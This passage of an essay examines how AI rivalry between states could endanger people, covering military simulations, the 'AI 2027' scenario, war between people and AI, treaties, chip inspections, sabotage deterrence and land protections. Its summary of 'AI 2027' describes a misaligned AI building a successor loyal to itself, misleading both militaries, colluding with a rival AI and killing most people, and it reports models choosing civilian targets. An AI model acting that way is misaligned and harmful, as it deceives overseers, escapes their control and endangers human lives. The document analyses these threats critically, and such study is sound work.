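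In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 often tried to limit its strikes to military targets, but the study did not measure regard for civilians. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) did measure it, in simulated military decisions. Every model chose some civilian targets, and both the rate of these choices and the estimated casualties rose as the simulation went on. Some models chose civilian targets more often than others, so an army's choice of model affects the risk to civilians.

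None of these experiments made a model choose between more resources for its state and the survival of a human population. They show that models can be greedy and aggressive in games. This is a reason to distrust them with such a choice, but it does not establish what they would do.

### When the owners lose control

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario by members of the AI Futures Project, has two endings. In the "race" ending, a leading American company has evidence that its best AI is *misaligned*, meaning its goals are not the ones its developers intended. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, with a Chinese rival only two months behind. The AI then designs a successor that is loyal to itself.

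By 2028 the American and Chinese AIs are each telling their country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both armies let AI act without human approval, and both governments set up zones where robot factories can multiply without regulation. In 2029 the AIs negotiate an end to the arms race. Both sides agree to hand control to a single new AI, which is supposed to serve everyone but serves the two AIs that designed it. People live comfortably on a generous income from the state. But by early 2030 factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and the only room left is where people live. The AI builds around them for about three months, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because they are in the way.

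Rivalry could account for about half of these steps, even though the AIs encourage some of them in the story.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The company keeps using a suspect AI | rivalry |
| The United States refuses a Chinese offer to pause | rivalry |
| Both armies remove human approval | rivalry |
| Both governments waive rules for robot factories | rivalry |
| The AIs make a deal at people's expense | misaligned AI |
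| Industry keeps expanding after the arms race ends | an AI or an owner that wants more |
| The AI kills people to free up land | misaligned AI, or an owner who orders it |

In the scenario, the rivalry ends before anyone needs the land that people live on. The rivalry helps explain how the AI gained control of armies and factories, but the AI kills people because of its goals. The scenario is therefore weak evidence that competition itself would drive a power to clear people away.

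The timetable is also hard to believe. The robot economy doubles roughly once a year in 2028. If its zones covered 10,000 square kilometres at the end of that year, covering even a tenth of the ocean by early 2030 would take about 12 doublings, or nearly one a month. *AI 2027* suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks, but this timetable would require them to fall that far almost at once.

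Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts that the final attack would succeed. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that widespread genetic sequencing of viruses would detect a quietly spreading bioweapon, and that a world advanced enough to build swarms of satellites around the sun could install such defences quickly. This is a good objection if people control the detectors, but in the story the AI has already captured governments and the media.

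Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies Fearon's bargaining model of war to a conflict between people and AI with broadly human abilities. If such an AI could act independently and had power comparable to people's, its interests might conflict with theirs, and two problems would make a settlement especially difficult.

The first is poor information. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to understand how it works, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same facts. Each could therefore expect to win a fight.

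The second is the commitment problem. An AI whose abilities suddenly improved could break any bargain it had made with people. Goldstein adds that people and AI may lack *focal points*, obvious limits that each side expects the other to respect. In the Second World War, for example, the main armies in Europe observed such a limit by not using poison gas on the battlefield.

Goldstein proposes measuring AI's abilities better, capping their improvement, designing AI to resemble people more closely, and giving AI a role in democratic institutions. The analysis assumes that AI has goals of its own, but it doesn't depend on rivalry between states. Such rivalry would make a cap harder to agree on, and if it sped up development, it would also make sudden jumps in ability more likely.

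Obedient AI would prevent both Goldstein's war and the betrayal in *AI 2027*, but it would not change its owner's incentives. If the AIs in *AI 2027* were obedient, the factories could still fill their zones, and the American and Chinese governments would have to decide whether to expand into the towns. The two governments would also still be rivals, unless they had negotiated a settlement of their own.

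## What could protect people while the rivalry lasts?

Rival governments have sometimes agreed to stop racing. If every AI power kept such an agreement, premise 3 would be false, because a power that holds back doesn't fall behind when the others hold back too. In the earlier contest, a cap of 10 doubled the energy available to people, but each ruler could gain by secretly breaking it.

### Battleships and Antarctica

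In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the total tonnage of their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. They agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years and scrapped dozens that they had already built or begun. Japan's navy thought it needed 70% of the American tonnage to defend its home waters, but the treaty allowed it only 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for either to attack Japan.

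The treaty provided for no inspections, but a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch, and the five countries mostly kept to its limits on battleships. It capped the weight of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed to build them, and Japan and Italy secretly exceeded the weight limit. Japanese naval officers increasingly resented the ratio. In December 1934 Japan announced it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later.

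The agreement therefore held for about 14 years among powers that distrusted one another, although it did not prevent the war that followed. A pause of that length in an AI race would give governments time to set up other protections.

The Antarctic Treaty, signed in 1959, is still in force. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and three of the claims overlapped. The treaty let them keep their claims but stopped anyone from enlarging them or making new ones. It also banned military bases and allowed the main parties, including the United States and the Soviet Union, to inspect one another's stations at any time. A further agreement in 1991 banned mining. Governments gave up little, since nobody lived there permanently and nobody knew how to mine it profitably. This is a reason to negotiate over claims early, before a resource is worth fighting over.

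### Counting chips

A limit on AI has to apply to something outsiders can count. Most proposals limit computing power, because training advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft international agreement. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and require monitoring of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit, so anyone trying to exceed it secretly in less time would have to hide many more.

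Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips store occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors could then check a random sample of chips against the owner's records. If an owner secretly used one chip in 1,000 for forbidden work, a sample of 3,000 chips would include at least one of those 95% of the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests a still speculative method in which an AI would examine the code on site and report only whether the owner has kept the rules, so that no human inspector learns any secrets.

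Sampling can't find undeclared chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that smuggled chips would supply 7% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. If smugglers can get chips around American export controls, they could also get some around a treaty.

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheat. In the earlier contest, a ruler who secretly broke the cap scored about 86 instead of 80, but both rulers scored 65 if the rival found out in time to match the spending. Cheating therefore raises a ruler's average score only if the chance of discovery is below about 30%. If secret work could win the whole prize, the cheater would score 115, and the chance of discovery would have to be at least 70% to deter cheating. Inspectors who are good enough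 for a contest over market share might therefore be much too weak for a race to superintelligence.

Technical progress would erode any fixed limit on training computation. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could use 10^24 calculations to train a model that would once have required 243 times as many. The draft agreement would therefore also restrict some research, which inspectors would find much harder to monitor than a building full of chips.

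A limit on training would also do little to protect a village on top of a mineral deposit, because a power could still run its existing AI in more robots and mines. A cap on each power's total computing capacity or electricity use would curb demand for resources more directly. It would also be easier to check, since a rival can estimate from space how much electricity a data centre uses.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

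So far, the American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI but not to build less of it. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

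After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without a person taking part. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work.

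Competition over supplies continued around the summit. Days before it, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China did not retaliate and extended its pause on export controls for gallium, germanium and antimony.

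Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a broader, international AI "pact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in December 2026. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico article, says that few people know what the pact would contain and that it would need American and Chinese approval.

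### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that treaties without verification would fail because each side would fear the other's secret work. In the meantime, it proposes that states threaten to disable any rival project that seems close to giving its owner dominance over everyone else, a scheme it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would begin with spying and might then secretly tamper with a rival AI's training so that the finished system performed badly. If that failed, they could use cyberattacks against cooling systems or nearby power plants and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

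If every state expected this response, none would gain by rushing ahead, and premise 3 would no longer hold for superintelligence. The threat could also encourage inspections, since rivals would have less reason to attack a data centre if a state showed them that it only served ordinary customers.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would be clear enough to deter anyone. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states know too little about their rivals' progress and could not be sure that an attack would stop it. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and officials could disagree for months about whether a rival had become dangerous. A government might then attack a project that was no threat, or wait until it was too late. Sabotage might also achieve little, because a company can keep copies of its models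 elsewhere.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making the steps of escalation clear in advance and agreeing not to fortify data centres. It estimates that building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual. But the war with Iran has already led the Emirates to consider burying part of a large AI project, and a rival could see similar work elsewhere as preparation for a bid for dominance.

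The scheme would not affect most of the competition for resources, because it applies only to AI projects that could upset the balance of power.

Attacks on power plants could also harm civilians. Homes, hospitals and water pumps often share a grid with data centres, and PJM's grid is already short of capacity. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends putting large data centres far from cities. If the data centres also had their own power plants, an attack on those plants would do less harm to everyone else. But remote places are seldom empty. People lived on Bikini Atoll and on the steppe near Semipalatinsk when governments chose them as remote sites for nuclear tests.

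### Land that people cannot sell

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a protection that could work even if premise 4 were true and nobody needed people's labour. People already own some of the land and other resources whose supply is fixed. If the law prohibited them from selling, they could keep using what they owned however expensive it became. Korinek and Stiglitz call the result a kind of human "reservation". People use energy up, so they would instead need a permanent right to a certain amount of it each year.

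The ban matters because many owners would want to sell. In the earlier example with fixed land, the rent on one unit rises from half a worker's wage to 16 times the wage. An owner who sold might live well on the money, but the owner's children would have to rent at the new price. Korinek and Stiglitz also expect AI systems to outbid human buyers, because the systems could be more patient and earn more from the land.

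Alternatively, the state could pay people an income that rises with the price of land and energy. Suppose each person in that example needs half a unit of land, which costs 0.10 to rent at first and 1.60 later. A payment fixed at 0.10 would then rent only one thirty-second of a unit, while one that rose with rents would always cover the half unit. If these people owned no land and a tax on landowners funded the whole payment, the tax would take half of all rent.

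Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that their proposal assumes AI systems will respect these rights. Human rulers might not respect them either. In 1887 the US Congress began dividing Native American reservations into individual plots that the owners could not sell for 25 years. It opened much of the remaining land to settlers, and in 1906 it let officials lift the ban on sales early. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million by 1934.

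Alaska's dividend has survived better, but it isn't guaranteed. The state has paid residents a yearly sum from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when oil revenue was low, the governor vetoed about half the payment, and Alaska's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans still receive a dividend, and they can vote against politicians who want to cut it.

A duty to share income can put people in more danger if nothing limits the ruler's use of force. In the model from *Strategic Mass Killings*, rulers who owed each person a share of income could gain by killing some of them. The law could remove part of that motive by passing people's land to their heirs, or by reserving a fixed share of output for the survivors to divide. The ruler would then save nothing when someone died. But a ruler might still profit by abolishing these rights, so people would also need courts that could overrule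 the government, or some other way to make it back down.

People outside the AI powers would be harder to protect, because national dividends usually go only to a country's own residents. They would need an international agreement, a foreign ally or enough force to defend their land.

### Votes, bills and pledges

Elections work against premise 4 because they keep rulers dependent on people's consent even if machines do all the work. In November 2026, anger about data centres and electricity prices helped Democrats win both houses of the US Congress, according to The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*. By then, the White House and members of both parties were promoting measures to protect households from higher bills.

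| Measure | What data centres would have to do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | provide or buy new power and pay for grid upgrades (voluntary) | 327 organisations listed |
| Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340) | pay the full extra cost of serving them, if state regulators choose to require it | passed the House 417–3 in September, then blocked in the Senate |
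| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) | pay for the electricity and grid upgrades they need | passed the Senate 62–33 and the House 249–176; Trump has signalled that he will sign it |
| No Harm Data Centers Act (H.R. 8033) | pay rates, approved by a federal regulator, that include the full cost of new plants and lines | pending |

The White House added nearly 200 signatories to its ratepayer protection pledge in July (Merino, *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge*, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026) gives the current total. The pledge is voluntary, so a company that broke it would mainly risk its reputation.

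H.R. 9340 passed the House easily, partly because it requires little of states. They would have to consider the new standard but could reject it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Greg Landsman Wants Federal Rules on Data Center Power Costs* (2026). Analysts quoted by Howland (2026) in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* thought it would largely reinforce what states were already doing. A Democratic senator blocked it for not going far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill* (2026).

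BAAJA is stronger. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) explains that the version released in September would protect other customers from costs caused by data centres that draw 20 megawatts or more. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate that data centres would pay about $55 billion towards power lines over ten years. That is $35 billion more than under current policy, or an extra $3.5 billion a year. The extra amount is less than the roughly $5.1 billion that the Cornell study estimated data centres underpaid in 2025 on four grids alone, although the study may have counted different costs. A data centre that pays for its own lines can also still raise the price that everyone pays at a capacity auction.

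The same law would make it harder for people to stop a project. According to KIOS's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026), critics say it weakens environmental laws and gives Native American tribes and the public less say. Courts and later administrations would also find it harder to change an approved project, even one they thought illegal. Its supporters expect faster building to lower electricity costs, and Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) notes that some clean-energy companies backed it for that reason. The law would therefore help people who compete with data centres for electricity but could hurt people who live where companies want to build. While urging the Senate to pass it, Trump warned that China would take any data centre America didn't want.

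The election was only partly responsible for BAAJA, since senators introduced the bill in September. One investment firm thought the result had cut the bill's chances from 40% to 25%, because many Democrats wanted tougher terms. Those Democrats may get another chance in January. Greg Landsman, the Ohio congressman behind H.R. 8033, plans a larger bill that would also provide for the return of land once data centres no longer use it, according to Saxena (2026) in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*.

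Elections protect people only while leaders who lose them give up power. Even then, voters may support policies that harm foreigners or an unpopular minority, and they may accept large sacrifices if they believe a rival is about to overtake their country.

### Keeping soldiers and workers necessary

If a law reserved certain military and police jobs for humans, the people in those jobs could refuse to fire on their neighbours. The Shenzhen understanding offers much weaker protection, because one officer could satisfy it by approving an operation that machines had planned and would carry out.

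The main obstacle to human checks is rivalry, since a government at war might drop them as soon as it thought the enemy had. An easier alternative is to build military AI that refuses illegal orders, as Forethought recommends in *AI-Enabled Coups*. This could work well against a general plotting a coup, but would offer little protection from a government that could change the law or retrain the AI.

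*The Intelligence Curse* aims to keep people economically necessary too. Drawing on Vitalik Buterin, Drago and Laine argue that society can choose which technologies to build first, even though it cannot choose which are possible. They favour tools that help people create value for themselves and challenge established companies. For example, a small firm with good AI tools might compete with a much larger one.

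This could delay premise 4 for years, but competition would eventually discourage it if machines did better alone. For some years after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people working with chess programs could still beat programs playing alone. Modern programs are so strong that a human partner is more likely to make them play worse. An employer whose machines did better alone would have to pay extra to keep human workers, and so would a country competing with one that had replaced its workers with machines.

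Useful work also protects people less than it seems to, as the Soviet and Chinese famines showed. A programme to preserve jobs would do more for people if it also protected their freedom to vote, strike and leave.

### Deserts, oceans and space

An AI power has less reason to take people's land if it can expand into deserts, oceans or space, so opening up such places would weaken premise 5. But a few million people live in the Sahara, many of them herders without formal title to the land they use, and they could lose that land if the desert is treated as unused.

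The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which the United States and China have both joined, already bars countries from claiming territory in space. It does not clearly settle who owns material taken from an asteroid or the Moon. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own what they extract, and a few other countries have similar laws. The 1979 Moon Agreement called for international rules on sharing such resources, but none of the leading space powers joined it.

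A shared system for managing resources can weaken once the resources look valuable, as deep-sea mining shows. The UN's law of the sea treaty puts minerals on the deep seabed under an international authority. The United States never joined the treaty, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends working on the legal framework for claims in space before AI speeds up progress, and the experience in Antarctica supports this. Governments may agree to share the solar system while none of them knows who will reach most of it first, but a clear leader would have much less reason to agree.

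Even growth in space could eventually affect people on Earth. If solar collectors closer to the sun than the Earth is captured 1% of the sun's light evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive 1% less sunlight, a drop of about 3.4 watts per square metre. That is similar in size to the warming effect of human activity so far, but it would cool the planet. The collectors would be gathering about 20 million times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Their owners could probably avoid the problem by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight to pass through.

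### Could AI end the competition by itself?

People who are more optimistic about advanced AI give three reasons to think competition will stop determining what happens. *The Intelligence Curse* addresses all three.

The first is *abundance*. AI might create so much wealth that rivals would have little left to fight over. Drago and Laine agree that wealth would soften the effects of competition and could keep people comfortable even after losing power. But they see no natural limit to greed or rivalry, and point out that tensions between countries have risen recently even though the world is richer than ever. Abundance would at least make it cheap to keep people alive, except where food and housing depended on scarce land.

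The second is *domination*, in which one company or country gains such a large lead that it can impose its will on everyone. Drago and Laine think this is unlikely, because they expect AI to advance more gradually and robotics to hold back its physical effects. They also consider it extremely dangerous, since nobody could remove a corrupt ruler or stop power from passing to a worse one. In the earlier contest, a victor with no rivals could leave its people nearly everything, but it would have no need to. Leopold faced no serious competitor in the Congo Free State, and the people there gained nothing from it.

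The third is *coordination*. AI could help people negotiate, build better institutions and make decisions together, so that humanity could choose its future deliberately. Drago and Laine would welcome this but doubt it will come in time, because they expect AI to replace workers before it transforms politics. That order isn't certain, because an AI able to inspect a data centre without revealing the site's secrets would need far fewer abilities than one able to replace a whole workforce. Governments could start testing AI inspectors now, but the United States and China would also have to agree on a limit for them to check.
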